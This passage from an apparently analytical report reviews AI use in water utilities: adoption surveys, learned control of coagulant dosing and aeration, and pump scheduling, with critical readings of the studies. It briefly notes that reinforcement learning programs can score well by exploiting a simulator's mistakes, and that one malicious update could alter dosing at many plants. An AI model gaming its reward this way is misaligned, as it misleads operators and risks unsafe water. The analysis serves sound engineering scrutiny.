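AI came later and has spread less. Rapp and colleagues carried out the first survey to give a usable number. They started with the 493 US community systems that serve at least 100,000 people, because they reasoned that these were the most likely to have tried AI. They searched online for each system's head of operations and invited 366 utilities, of which 49 (13 percent) replied.

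Twelve of the 49 had used AI. All 12 described experiments, partial integration or analyses that staff ran by hand, and none had a full-scale system in continuous use. Of the other 37, 25 planned to use AI within five years or thought they might.

With so few replies, chance alone could put the 24 percent off by as much as 12 percentage points. The direction of any bias is harder to judge. Some of the people contacted said they did not know how to answer, which suggests that utilities without AI were less likely to take part, and that would make the figure too high. But some managers may not know that software they bought contains machine learning, which would make it too low. Rapp and colleagues finished the study before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so it describes the sector before generative AI.

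The newest large survey measures expectations and policies on AI rather than how many plants use it. AWWA surveys water professionals every year, and 2,171 of them answered between September 21 and October 31, 2025. AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) reports that 56 percent expect generative AI to have some positive effect and 49 percent say they have no policy on using it. A utility may lack a policy because nobody there uses the technology or because employees use it without rules. The sample also consists of volunteers and counts people instead of utilities, so a city with ten respondents weighs ten times as much as a village with one. Few community systems have more than 10,000 connections, but Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA’s State of the Water Industry report* says about two-thirds of respondents were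 experienced utility staff at systems that large.

The market research firm Bluefield Research documented 107 AI initiatives led by utilities in 2025, across North America, Europe, Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and Latin America, according to the interview *Water utilities aren’t just adopting AI. They’re setting the standard* (Alexander and Edwards, 2026). Edwards is a research director at Bluefield, and Alexander heads AI at Xylem, which sells equipment and software to utilities and published the interview. Both have a commercial interest in the idea that adoption is well under way. The count shows that utilities on several continents are trying AI, but it cannot give an adoption rate, because one utility may run several projects and others may run projects that Bluefield missed. Even if each of the 107 belonged to a different American community water system, they would represent only 0.2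 percent of those systems.

These sources all group very different uses under one label. How much leverage each use gives AI depends on what happens after the software produces an answer.

In offices, AI writes text or answers questions. DC Water, which serves Washington, has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about bills and water use in several languages. The number of DC Water employees using Microsoft's Copilot assistant doubled in a year. A wrong answer from the chatbot can mislead a customer or expose private data, but the chatbot does not set chlorine doses. AWWA's question about generative AI probably captures much of this kind of use.

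For leaks and aging pipes, the software usually produces a list of places to inspect, and a crew decides where to dig. Rapp and colleagues found that research on AI in water utilities dealt most often with this work. Utilities also had room to automate more of it. In GAO's survey, 72 percent had at some point searched for leaks with a ground microphone, which a worker carries along the pipe, but only 36 percent had used acoustic loggers, which record sound at fixed points. A bad prediction wastes a day's digging or lets a leak continue, but it doesn't give the software control over the water supply.

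Plant control is the use that could give software direct power over water service, and it has the least evidence. Of the 12 AI users in the 2023 study, two reported using AI in treatment, five in the distribution network and two in both, but those answers covered analysis as well as control. The Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which has 14 wastewater plants, has tested generative AI tools for reducing power use and adjusting chemical doses. It has also worked with other utilities on a shared system of AI agents.

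Alexander describes the proper arrangement as "AI recommends. Humans decide. Always," which is advisory mode. But this is a vendor's principle, and none of these surveys measured how many utilities follow it or how often operators reject a recommendation.

### Why adoption has been slow

Respondents to the 2023 study most often cited money and staffing as obstacles to using AI. They could not tell whether AI would pay for itself, and they had few finished projects to judge from. One said that software and programmers cost more than trained water professionals. Utilities also had trouble finding people who understood AI, and some said that their existing staff were too busy to take it on.

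Data was the next barrier. A model needs a long record of accurate measurements, which is hard to collect even at a medium-sized or large utility. A plant on one of the manual steps of the scale may have only an operator's logbook. The lack of sensors and SCADA is therefore itself a barrier to AI, and a small system would have to pay for both.

Other managers saw no need. One knew of no process that SCADA had not already automated, and another had seen few practical benefits over current methods. They may be right about a utility with one well and one tank, where a float switch costs little and already does the job. Rapp and colleagues similarly expected much lower adoption among small utilities because their systems are less complex.

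Some of the reluctance concerned safety. Several respondents wanted critical decisions left to people, and one insisted that a water system should never be "set on automatic." Another feared that operators would stop learning how to do the work and be unable to cope in an emergency if the AI failed. Respondents mentioned cybersecurity less often, perhaps because so few utilities had an AI system to protect.

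Cybersecurity has become a more pressing concern as more utilities adopt automation, especially for small systems. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reports from AWWA's 2026 survey that almost a quarter of small systems have little or no ability to carry out cybersecurity measures. A small utility that buys remote monitoring or AI software to make up for missing staff may also be connecting its pumps to an outside network for the first time, with nobody to secure the connection.

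## Machine learning for chemical dosing and aeration

The surveys found little AI in plant control, so the evidence on what it can do there comes mainly from research papers. Many of them deal with how much coagulant to add to river water or how much air to blow into sewage. Their results are hard to compare because the software had very different amounts of control. Some of it worked in advisory mode or closed-loop control, but much of it only made offline predictions, in which researchers test a model on stored records without changing anything at the plant. A model that predicts well offline may still be unsafe for controlling a pump.

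### Why a wrong coagulant dose is slow to correct

The right coagulant dose depends on what is in the river water, and operators usually find it with a jar test. The test in the Kentucky manual takes about an hour and a half. *Impact of an Extreme Winter Storm Event on the Coagulation/Flocculation Processes* (Qiu, Lv and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of similar length at a plant in Decatur, Alabama, with 71.5 minutes of stirring at six speeds and 21 minutes of settling. A shorter test in *Risk-based management of drinking water safety in Australia* took half an hour and compared alum doses of 0, 10 and 30 milligrams per liter (mg/L).

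*Some Hardware and Instrumentation Aspects of the Development of an Automation System* describes a prototype that runs jar tests automatically. Its builders tried it on raw water from five plants in Extremadura, Spain. Such a machine saves the operator time, but the floc still needs time to form and settle. Plants typically revise the dose once a day and adjust the chemical pump to the flow in between, according to *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Coagulant Dosing in Drinking Water Treatment Plants* (2025), a study of a large Korean plant.

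Delay makes it hard to automate the job with feedback, the obvious method, in which a controller measures the settled water and adds coagulant when it is too cloudy. In the Kentucky example, the delay is about two hours. Suppose a storm muddies the river and the controller raises the dose by 2 mg/L every 15 minutes while the settled water stays cloudy. It will raise the dose eight times, by 16 mg/L in all, before the first increase has any visible effect. If 4 mg/L would have been enough, some of the water in the basins now has 12 mg/L too much. Too much coagulant also makes floc settle badly, so the water may stay cloudy and the controller may add still more.

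An engineer can make the controller wait two hours after each change, but then it can make only 12 corrections a day. Feed-forward control instead sets the dose from measurements of the raw water as it arrives. This requires a formula linking those measurements to the dose needed. Machine learning can derive this formula from the plant's records.

### Choosing the lowest dose that meets a limit

Plants measure turbidity in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). Water looks cloudy at 4 NTU and crystal clear below 1. The learned method has four steps:

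1. Engineers collect past measurements of raw turbidity, pH, temperature and flow, along with the coagulant dose at the time. They match each record with the turbidity of the same water after it had settled.
2. They fit a model that predicts settled turbidity from the raw water and the dose.
3. During operation, the program takes the latest raw-water measurements and runs the model for a range of possible doses.
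4. It selects the lowest dose for which the predicted turbidity is within the plant's limit.

Mathematically, this is a constrained minimization. Let *x* stand for the raw-water measurements, *d* for the dose and *f*(*x*, *d*) for the predicted settled turbidity. The program solves:

minimize *d*, subject to *f*(*x*, *d*) + *m* ≤ *L* and *a* ≤ *d* ≤ *b*

Here *L* is the turbidity limit, *m* is a safety margin for errors in the prediction, and *a* and *b* are the smallest and largest doses that engineers allow. Suppose the limit is 1.0 NTU, the margin is 0.1, and the model makes these predictions for the water now entering the plant:

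| Dose (mg/L) | Predicted settled turbidity (NTU) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 0.9 |
| 28 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 1.3 |

The program would choose 24 mg/L. A cautious operator might prefer 28 mg/L, which uses 17 percent more coagulant but gives slightly clearer water. A program with a different goal might also choose 28. The model in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Settled Water Turbidity for Optimizing Alum Dosage* (2026), for example, helps staff find the dose with the lowest predicted turbidity, which is not necessarily the cheapest acceptable dose.

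That study was entirely offline and used 7,975 hourly records from Sri Lanka's Ambathale plant. Its best model had a typical error (root mean square error) of 0.52 NTU. With a model that inaccurate, a plant with a limit of 1 NTU would have to aim for about 0.5 NTU to leave a margin of one typical error. Aiming lower takes more coagulant, so a poor model can use up the savings expected from the optimization.

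*Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal* reviews work by Kim and colleagues, who set a turbidity limit of 1.0 NTU and gave their model eight inputs, including alkalinity and organic carbon. They then lowered the predicted doses by 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent to estimate how much cloudier the settled water would become. A model can also account for factors other than the dose. In *Knowledge embedding and interpretable machine learning optimize comprehensive benefits for water treatment*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) built limits on water quality, energy use and cost into their model. They report 16 percent lower turbidity and 10 percent lower dosing costs, but those figures are based partly on simulation.

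### Learning from past operators

Some researchers take a simpler approach and train a model to predict the dose that operators chose. The Korean study did this with 8,303 hourly records from 2020. The model's inputs were temperature, turbidity, pH, electrical conductivity, color and the average dose over the previous day.

The predictions depended mostly on the previous day's dose. In the simplest version of the model, raising that dose by one unit raised the predicted dose by 0.83 units. A jump of 100 NTU in the river's turbidity raised the prediction by less than 0.1 units, in a year when the average monthly dose ranged from 0.7 to 2.2 units. The study attributes the influence of the previous day's dose partly to aluminum compounds that stay active in the plant for several hours, and partly to the operators' habit of adjusting the dose once a day.

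A more flexible version reduced the average error from 8.6 to 7.0 percent. This error is the difference between the model's dose and the operators' dose, so a model with no error would repeat any overdoses the operators made. Nobody knows how close the operators came to the dose the water needed, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* that operators often add too much coagulant to be sure of meeting the standard.

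A model that predicts settled turbidity does not directly copy operators' decisions, but their habits still shape its training data. Operators add more coagulant when the river is dirty, and dirty water is also harder to clear, so high doses and cloudy settled water tend to occur together in the records. If the inputs do not fully capture how dirty the river was, the model may predict that extra coagulant makes water cloudier. The records also contain few low doses from when the river was dirty, because a careful operator would not risk one. An optimizer looking for the lowest acceptable dose therefore searches where the model has the least data.

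Huang and colleagues dealt with this by training their model on jar tests. In a beaker, researchers can try a dose that is far too low without endangering anyone, and they can vary one condition at a time. However, a beaker only approximates a full-size basin.

The way researchers test a model can also make it look better than it is. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues, in *Enhancing coagulation prediction in water treatment*, compared 14 models on three years of data from a Texas plant. The models scored higher when the team picked test samples at random than when it trained on earlier data and tested on later data. With a random split, the training data can include samples taken shortly before and after each test sample, when the water was nearly the same. Testing on later data is fairer because a plant has to dose water that arrives after the model is trained.

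Even that test can miss the hardest conditions. The Korean study tested its model on the last quarter of its records, roughly October to December, so August, the muddiest month on average, was in the training data.

### Storms that the records do not cover

Errors in the simplest Korean model rose sharply when the river's turbidity was above 30 NTU or the water was colder than 10 °C. The study reports that the flexible version performed better in these conditions. But the highest turbidity in the data was exactly 100 NTU in both August and October, which suggests that the meter or the database capped higher readings. The model may therefore never have had accurate readings from the most turbid hours of the year.

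A rare storm can badly upset dosing, as one did at the Decatur plant on January 1, 2011. It brought 3.8 inches of rain, and the temperature fell from 21 °C to 7 °C overnight. Operators raised the coagulant dose from its usual level of about 30 mg/L to as much as 86 mg/L. The treated water's turbidity still exceeded 15 NTU, against a limit of 0.3 NTU, and the plant had to shut down for three days.

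Qiu and colleagues later tried to reproduce the failure. They collected sediment samples from 22 places along the river and stirred each into river water until it reached 70 NTU, about as cloudy as the river had been during the storm. At normal temperature, the usual dose lowered turbidity to 0.10–0.32 NTU, so sediment alone could not explain the failure. They then chilled the water to 7 °C and added organic matter extracted from the sediment, which raised organic carbon from 3.4 to 6.14 mg/L. This time the usual dose left the water at about 16 NTU.

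The river's pH stayed about the same during the storm. A dosing program that relied on turbidity, pH, temperature and flow would not have measured the main cause, and it would probably have recommended too little coagulant. Qiu and colleagues suggest 19 kilograms of coagulant for each kilogram of organic carbon, or about 117 mg/L in their simulated storm. That is nearly four times the usual dose and might exceed a program's upper limit. They also recommend treating such water with permanganate first, which a program connected only to the coagulant pump could not do.

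The human operators also failed, so the case does not prove that people handle storms better than software. Better measurements would have helped either the operators or the software. The river's color, for instance, rose from its usual 10 to 20 units to more than 127.

Zhang and colleagues' program detects unfamiliar water by scoring how closely the incoming water resembles the training data. The score determines which of three algorithms makes the prediction. A plant could use the same score to determine when an operator should decide instead. The Texas program is advisory and sends its recommendations to staff through a digital twin (a computer model of the plant that updates with live data).

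### Results from working drinking water plants

Machine learning at treatment plants has only recently moved from prediction to control. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) tested whether software could learn to make useful predictions at a real treatment plant and left control of the chemical feed as a next step.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid data and knowledge driven approach for determining coagulant dosing*, installed a closed-loop dosing control system in a working plant. One neural network predicts the dose from the incoming water, and another predicts the resulting turbidity. The system combines this feed-forward control with feedback and uses rules based on expert knowledge as a check on the neural networks.

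Average coagulant use was 7.83 mg/L (27.96 percent) lower in 2023 than in 2021, which implies a drop from roughly 28 to 20 mg/L. The turbidity of the treated water also varied slightly less than before, so using less coagulant does not seem to have made the water quality less stable.

This before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the reduction came from the software. The river may have been cleaner in 2023 than in 2021. The plant may have changed its coagulant or repaired its pumps, and new sensors could have helped the operators even without a learned model. A stronger test would run the software on one of two parallel treatment lines fed by the same river, or alternate weekly between the software and the operators.

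If the software did cause most of the reduction, part of it probably came from cutting the extra coagulant that operators had been adding to be safe. That extra costs money every day, but it also protects the plant when the river changes faster than expected. A yearly average for coagulant use cannot show how much of this protection the plant gave up.

Huang and colleagues report a somewhat larger saving. In on-site evaluations, their system reduced coagulant use by 33.7 percent and the energy for slow stirring by 81.4 percent. The system estimates the best settings, so the results are evidence that its advice is good, but they don't show that it could safely run a plant by itself. Slowing the paddles by 43 percent would be enough to save that much energy, because the power needed to turn a paddle rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Most dosing models ignore stirring speed, and Huang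 and colleagues put the savings from earlier models at no more than 10 percent.

### Chlorine at a small plant

Both of these systems need a plant with good instruments. In *Hybrid machine learning model for disinfectant dosing in small-scale water treatment*, Sato, Belo and colleagues (2025) tried machine learning at a plant whose records have gaps. They trained models to predict chlorine and fluoride doses at the plant, which is in Brazabrantes, Brazil, and treats up to 14 liters a second. To fill the gaps, they split each series of measurements into a long-term trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder. They tested the models offline, on records from periods kept out of the training data.

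The best chlorine model explained about 90 percent of the variation in the dose, with a typical error of 0.40 mg/L. That is a large error for a plant that must keep the chlorine remaining in its water between 0.2 and 1.0 mg/L. The 90 percent is also inflated, because it is easy to predict that the plant will add no chlorine when no water is flowing. The plant was probably idle much of the time, since recorded flow averaged less than half of its capacity and sometimes fell to zero.

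Sato and colleagues estimate that better dosing would prevent about 490 grams a month of trihalomethanes, by-products that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, and assumed that the plant runs at 14 liters a second all month. At the average flow in the plant's records, the same method gives about 210 grams.

A small plant might want such a system mainly to save on labor. Sato and colleagues estimate yearly savings of $35,028, of which $26,998 is labor, because automatic dosing would let the plant end its 12-hour operator shifts. Chemicals account for only $142, and the rest is a fine that the plant might avoid. But the labor savings depend on closed-loop control, which they left for future research.

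A utility that adopted the software to save operator hours would need those hours back at short notice if the software failed. It could therefore come to depend on software that saves almost nothing on chemicals.

Many small systems could not use the model yet. Sato and colleagues estimate that only about 20 percent of Brazilian treatment plants keep records good enough to train one. The model also performs worse when turbidity is high or more than 30 percent of the data is missing. They designed it for rivers and lakes and warn that it would not transfer directly to groundwater, which most US community systems rely on. Well water also tends to have few particles, so many of those systems have no coagulant dose to optimize.

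### Why sewage treatment needs so much air

Blowers are usually the largest use of electricity at a wastewater plant. *Incremental machine learning and genetic algorithm for optimization and dynamic aeration control* attributes more than half of a plant's power consumption to aeration, and Wang, Lu and colleagues give a range of 50 to 70 percent in *From Data to Decision*. The bacteria need oxygen day and night. Only about a fifth of air is oxygen, but the blowers have to push all of the air to the bottom of a tank several meters deep. Each bubble then rises to the surface within seconds, still holding much of its oxygen.

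Plants usually control aeration with a closed loop. A sensor measures the dissolved oxygen in the tank, and a controller speeds up or slows down the blowers to hold a setpoint, often around 2 mg/L. If the setpoint is too low, the bacteria cannot convert all the ammonia in the sewage to nitrate, and some ammonia reaches the river.

A dissolved-oxygen setpoint that is too high wastes power, because oxygen dissolves more slowly as the water approaches the most it can hold, about 9 mg/L at room temperature. Raising the setpoint from 2 to 4 mg/L shrinks the gap to that limit from 7 to 5 mg/L, so delivering the same amount of oxygen takes about 40 percent more air.

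Too much air can also waste chemicals. Many plants remove nitrate in a separate zone without oxygen, where bacteria turn it into nitrogen gas. The bacteria need carbon for this, and operators may add sodium acetate if the sewage contains too little. Water returning from the aerated tank can carry leftover oxygen into this zone. The bacteria then consume the oxygen before the nitrate, which uses up some of the acetate.

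An ordinary controller holds the setpoint a person gives it. A learned controller can change the setpoint as the incoming sewage changes, start adding air before a morning peak arrives, and adjust the air and chemicals together.

### What learned control has saved in wastewater

The broadest test at a full-scale municipal plant is by Show, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of denitrification carbon source, nitrification aeration and coagulants dosing*. Their closed-loop software adjusted treatment automatically using live sensor data. Compared with manual operation, the plant used over 8 percent less electricity for aeration, 11 percent less sodium acetate, and 34 and 66 percent less of two coagulants. It met its discharge limits and saved about $206,500 a year.

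If aeration takes 50 to 70 percent of a plant's electricity, an 8 percent cut in aeration lowers total electricity use by only about 4 to 6 percent. The much larger cuts in coagulant suggest that operators had been adding extra to be safe, as they do at drinking water plants. But Show and colleagues compared their software with human operators, so a conventional automatic controller with good sensors might have achieved some of the same savings. The software is also proprietary, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell what produced the savings.

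In *Multimodal Machine Learning Guides Low Carbon Aeration Strategies in Urban Wastewater Treatment* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues combined images with ordinary plant data to predict how much air was needed. In a full-scale test, operating costs were 19.8 percent lower than with fuzzy control, an older automatic method that follows rules such as "if oxygen is low and falling, add much more air." This more demanding comparison is better evidence that the learning itself helped, although the result comes from a single plant. The team also released its models publicly.

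*Integrated real-time intelligent control for wastewater treatment plants* (2025) reports energy savings of up to 24.3 percent from a model that updates itself every three hours. This is a best case, and it is safest to treat it as a modeling result. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) reports operating a plant on the energy in its own biogas, but only in a standard computer simulation. The controller repeatedly calculates the best sequence of actions from a model of the process. Such simulations let engineers try ideas that would be too risky at a real plant, but the results are still offline.

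In reinforcement learning, software learns a control rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. This method depends especially on simulation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* (2026) rules out trial and error at a live plant because a bad attempt could send polluted water into a river. The researchers instead built a virtual copy of a plant in northern China from 227 records, about one a day. They trained each program on it for 50,000 steps, or about 220 for every real record. The reward favored clean water and low chemical use. The best program averaged 70.3 points, compared with 61.0 for the proportional control that plants use in practice.

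The virtual plant also produced the results used to score the programs, so a program can score well by exploiting the model's mistakes, and more practice does not correct those mistakes. The two best programs settled on low doses. These may be a real saving, or the virtual plant may underestimate the harm from adding too little.

Some of the data also looks doubtful. The highest oxygen reading in the plant's records is 21.79 mg/L, but water in contact with air holds only about 15 mg/L even at its freezing point, so the sensor was probably faulty.

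*A Cross-Domain Multi-Objective Optimization Framework for Wastewater Aeration Systems* (2026) gives an example of the same problem. When the incoming sewage is weak, an optimizer may select no air at all, because that is the cheapest setting and the model predicts that the plant will still meet its limits. That prediction is a guess, since the model has no records of a plant running without air. The paper proposes calculating from chemistry how much oxygen the bacteria need and penalizing any setting that supplies less.

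A penalty of this kind does not help if the sensors are wrong. Wang, Lu and colleagues note that sensors drift as they become fouled, and that recalibrating them interrupts the data. The review *Application of AI based techniques for anomaly management in wastewater* lists sensor and pump failures among the problems treatment plants regularly face. If an oxygen sensor reads 1 mg/L too high, a closed loop will reduce the air until the reading is back at the setpoint, and the screen will look normal while the bacteria get too little oxygen. Ordinary controllers have this weakness too, but a learned controller can make it worse if it adjusts several chemicals in response to the same false reading.

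### Moving a model from one plant to another

Each plant has its own tanks, sensors and sewage, so a model that works at one plant may fail at the next. The 2026 aeration study tried to solve this problem for new plants with no aeration records. It trained a network to ignore features that reveal which plant the data came from and to rely on relationships that hold at both plants. Prediction errors for the removal of organic pollution and nitrogen stayed within 1 percent, but the test was offline.

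How far an AI's control could spread depends partly on how easily models transfer between plants. If a supplier has to collect records, train a model and check it separately at every plant, fragmentation will slow the spread of learned control even among utilities that want it. Models that transfer easily would remove much of that work and make the technology usable at plants with poor records. But many separately owned plants would then run the same software, so one faulty or malicious update could change the air or chemical dose at all of them.

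## Machine learning for pump scheduling

Pumping is easier to describe in equations than coagulation or sewage treatment. The power needed to lift water follows from basic physics, and the level in a tank depends only on how much water enters and leaves. *Advancing Demand Response in the Water Sector* (Good, Musabandesu and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have tried to schedule pumps by computer since the 1970s. Several large US utilities have used commercial pump-scheduling programs since the 2000s. Machine learning therefore has to improve on methods that already save money.

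### The cost of lifting water

The electrical power that a pump draws is

*P* = *ρgQH*/*η*

Here *ρ* is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic meter), *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 meters per second squared), and *Q* is the flow. *H* is the height of the lift plus an allowance for friction in the pipes, and *η* is the efficiency, the share of the electricity that goes into moving water. A pump that lifts 0.1 cubic meters a second by 60 meters at 75 percent efficiency needs 1,000 × 9.81 × 0.1 × 60 ÷ 0.75 = 78,480 watts, or about 78 kilowatts (kW).

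The pump uses 471 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in six hours. Running it when electricity is $0.15 per kWh cheaper saves about $71 a day, or $26,000 a year, although it uses as much electricity as before. The utility also needs somewhere to store the water until customers want it, and six hours of pumping delivers 2,160 cubic meters (570,000 gallons).

Software can also reduce the energy used by raising *η*. Every pump has a flow at which it is most efficient, and it wastes more power the further it runs from that point. If a better choice of pumps raised the efficiency from 75 to 80 percent, the same lift would take 74 kW, a saving of 6 percent at any hour of the day.

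The scheduling problem is to choose which pumps run in each hour so that the electricity bill is as low as possible while tank levels and pressures stay within limits. For a single tank, it looks like this:

minimize the sum over all hours of *c*(*t*) × *P*(*t*)

subject to *V*(*t* + 1) = *V*(*t*) + *Q*(*t*) − *D*(*t*), *V*min ≤ *V*(*t*) ≤ *V*max, and *p*(*t*) ≥ *p*min

Here *c*(*t*) is the price of electricity in hour *t*, *V*(*t*) is the volume in the tank, *Q*(*t*) is the volume the pumps deliver during the hour, *D*(*t*) is the volume customers use during the hour, and *p*(*t*) is the lowest pressure in the network. Four pumps that can each be on or off allow 16 combinations an hour and about 8 × 10²⁸ schedules a day. The hours also depend on one another, because the water in the tank at 6 p.m. may have arrived at 3 a.m.

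Many electricity tariffs complicate pump scheduling with a demand charge, a fee based on the highest power a customer draws during the month. Suppose a utility avoids the expensive hours by running a second 78 kW pump at night. At $20 per kW, the higher peak would cost about $1,570 a month, or three-quarters of the $2,100 the utility saves by pumping in cheaper hours. Good and colleagues simulated 702 California water systems and found that demand charges kept utilities pumping at a flat rate through the day instead of shifting when they pumped.

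### Level rules, optimizers and learned programs

Most utilities use fixed rules based on tank level, pressure or time of day, like the float switch that starts a pump at 12 feet and stops it at 18. A level rule responds to the actual water level, so it works without an accurate demand forecast. But it doesn't account for the price of electricity and will start the pump at 5 p.m. if that is when the tank reaches 12 feet.

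An optimizer forecasts demand and prices, uses a hydraulic model to calculate how each schedule would affect tank levels and pressures, and searches for the cheapest schedule that keeps them within limits. Many of these models use the methods of EPANET, EPA's free pipe-network simulator. The optimizer usually repeats the calculation as new measurements arrive, because a schedule fixed the day before could leave customers short of water if they used more than expected. It also needs an accurate model, but Good and colleagues found that the vast majority of utilities' models are not calibrated well enough to guide operations.

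One way to deal with errors is to plan for the worst of them. Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025) did this for a model of Randers, a medium-sized Danish town, in *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*. They fitted a simple equation for the tank levels to EPANET simulations, recorded the largest difference between the two, and added the largest errors in demand forecasts. Their optimizer accepts a plan only if the tanks would stay within limits under any combination of errors up to those sizes. It kept to the limits better than ordinary optimizers at a similar cost. However, the team measured the equation's error against EPANET, not the real tanks, so the safety margin doesn't cover mistakes in the EPANET model itself.

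With reinforcement learning, the software learns a control rule beforehand and does not have to search for a new schedule each time. Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022), in *The Pump Scheduling Problem*, set this up for a real facility in Germany with four fixed-speed pumps and 16,000 cubic meters of elevated storage. They published three years of its records at one-minute intervals, along with a simulator. Their version of the problem has three parts:

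- The state is what the program knows when it decides. It includes the tank level, current water use, the time of day, the month, the last pump choice and how long each pump has run that day.
- The action is to run one of the four pumps or none.
- The reward is a score for each minute. It rises when a pump moves more water per kilowatt and falls when the program switches pumps too often or lets the water drop below 3 meters. The program also earns a bonus for letting the level fall below 6 meters once a day, because this replaces old water in the tank.

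The program makes 1,440 decisions in each simulated day and learns which ones bring the highest total reward. Once trained, it can choose a pump almost instantly, while an optimizer may need minutes to search.

As with chemical dosing, training takes place in a simulator, since a random action in a real town could empty a tank or burst a pipe. The German facility's records cannot replace the simulator, because they mostly show a single routine. Operators filled the tanks before the morning peak, let the levels fall during the day and generally used each pump at most once a day.

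A model trained on an inaccurate simulator can learn to schedule pumps badly. The simulator from Donâncio and colleagues leaves out pump efficiency (*η*) when it calculates electricity use, so two pumps that deliver the same flow at the same pressure appear to use the same amount of electricity, even if one is far less efficient.

Small errors in the simulator also add up. The town in the earlier example uses 300 gallons a minute and has a tank that holds 10,000 gallons per foot. If the simulator understates the town's water use by 20 gallons a minute, it will overstate the tank level by almost 3 feet after a day. In live operation, a level sensor corrects the error at each decision, but the program may already have learned in simulation to let the tank fall too close to its lower limit.

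### Savings in simulation

*Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems Using Probabilistic Water Demand* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026) tested an optimizer on data from a German supplier that, in the study, buys all its electricity at market prices. The optimizer forecasts demand and prices with statistical models fitted to earlier years. In simulations of 100 periods from 2025, it cut costs by up to 9 percent, or about €236,000 a year, compared with a schedule that refilled the tanks at night and ignored price changes.

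Perfect price forecasts would have added only a little to the savings, and uncertainty about water demand mattered more. Planning for several possible futures cost about as much as planning for one, but kept the tanks within their limits for longer. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the program used wind and solar forecasts that come out only after the electricity auction closes. The program could also let storage fall to about one hour of unusually high demand, leaving little reserve for an emergency.

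Reinforcement learning has been better at keeping tanks within their limits than at cutting costs. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained programs on data from a utility with six reservoirs. In 330 test cases, the utility's historical control settings produced 9,493 violations of tank limits. A program trained only to respect the limits had 661 violations, 93 percent fewer, but cost 1.1 percent more to run. A program that also considered cost had 1,192 violations and saved 0.2 percent.

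Patel's team gave tank limits 70 percent of the weight in the second program's reward, which helps explain the small saving. The published formula also adds the energy cost to the reward instead of subtracting it. This may be a misprint, but if the software contained the same error, the program was rewarded for spending more on energy.

The programs could change pump settings every 15 minutes, which is hard on the equipment. When Patel and colleagues limited the changes to 12 a day in a further set of tests, the programs reduced violations by 60 percent instead of 80. They also tried a hybrid that copies the control settings from the most similar day in the utility's records and lets the learned program take over when the simulator predicts a violation. One version reduced the extent of violations by 23 percent during the takeover and 15 percent afterward. These reductions are much smaller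 than the learned programs achieved alone, but the hybrid keeps the pumps closer to a routine that operators know.

In *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, a learned program also made a simulated town network more resilient than the default tank-level rules did. Neither result guarantees that a learned program will stay within a limit. A penalty in the reward only discourages violations, and the program may allow some of them to lower the electricity bill.

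In *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*, Islam, Yao and colleagues put a set of written rules between the learned program and the pumps. The rules override the program's action if a tank is outside its safe range or heading out of it. In a simulated week on a standard test network with seven tanks, the share of readings within the safe range rose from 76 to 85 percent. The average cost score rose from 0.168 to 0.218, on a compressed scale that does not translate directly into money.

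Tanks were still outside the range 15 percent of the time. One tank's time within the range fell from 98 to 83 percent because the rules for its pumps were based only on a neighboring tank. A written rule can be as incomplete as a learned one, but an engineer can read it and find the gap. With the supervisor, a utility can also change a limit for the summer without retraining the program.

The best design also depends on the equipment. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial neural network-based pump operation policy models for energy cost minimisation*, compared two kinds of neural network on two water systems. One kind cut costs more with fixed-speed pumps. With a variable-speed pump, both worked reasonably well, and the better choice depended on whether demand or electricity prices were high.

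Learned software can also set pressures and leave ordinary controllers to run the pumps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pressure Optimization in Water Distribution Networks*, Cyriac and Chacko (2026) trained a program on a calibrated model of a network in Abu Dhabi. It adjusts the pressure setpoints of several pumping stations so that no district falls below its minimum pressure and no pipe carries more pressure than necessary. In the model, this reduced energy use and the risk of pipe damage.

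Large language models have so far had a more indirect role. Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WaterAdmin* that language models should not control pumps directly, because they can choose physically impossible actions, produce poor solutions and respond too slowly. In their system, a language model reads about local events and predicts water demand, and a smaller trained program then sets the pumps. In simulation, adding the language model cut energy use by 71 percent compared with the trained program alone.

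That saving looks less impressive because pressure fell below the 20-pound minimum in 15 percent of cases with the language model, compared with 3 percent under the simulator's built-in rules. Those rules were a poor baseline, since they used far more energy and exceeded the maximum pressure 93 percent of the time. But low pressure is the more dangerous error because it can leave firefighters without water. The test also relied on event descriptions that ChatGPT wrote to match known levels of demand, and real announcements may be much less informative.

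### Savings at working utilities

The largest documented savings come from older commercial optimizers. El Paso, Texas, bought one called Aquadapt in 2012, when its system served more than 800,000 people and drew on 150 wells, according to Environmental Protection's *El Paso Implements Energy Management* (2012). The software, which Suez now sells under another name, produces a new pump and valve schedule every 30 minutes. El Paso Water's *EPWater nationally recognized for energy-efficiency practices* (2025) credits it with 10 percent lower energy costs, 6 percent better pump efficiency and savings of about $1 million a year.

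If the efficiency gain reduced electricity use by nearly 6 percent, more than half of El Paso's saving came from using less electricity and the rest from using it at cheaper times. The utility's newsletter, *Strides in energy efficiency*, describes the schedules as recommendations to control-room staff, so the system operates in advisory mode. To use the schedules, the utility had to reprogram its SCADA system and change the operators' daily routines.

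Derceto, which developed Aquadapt, reported similar results from four other large utilities. The table gives figures from a company presentation (Derceto 2009). The counts for East Bay cover only the third of its system that the software controlled.

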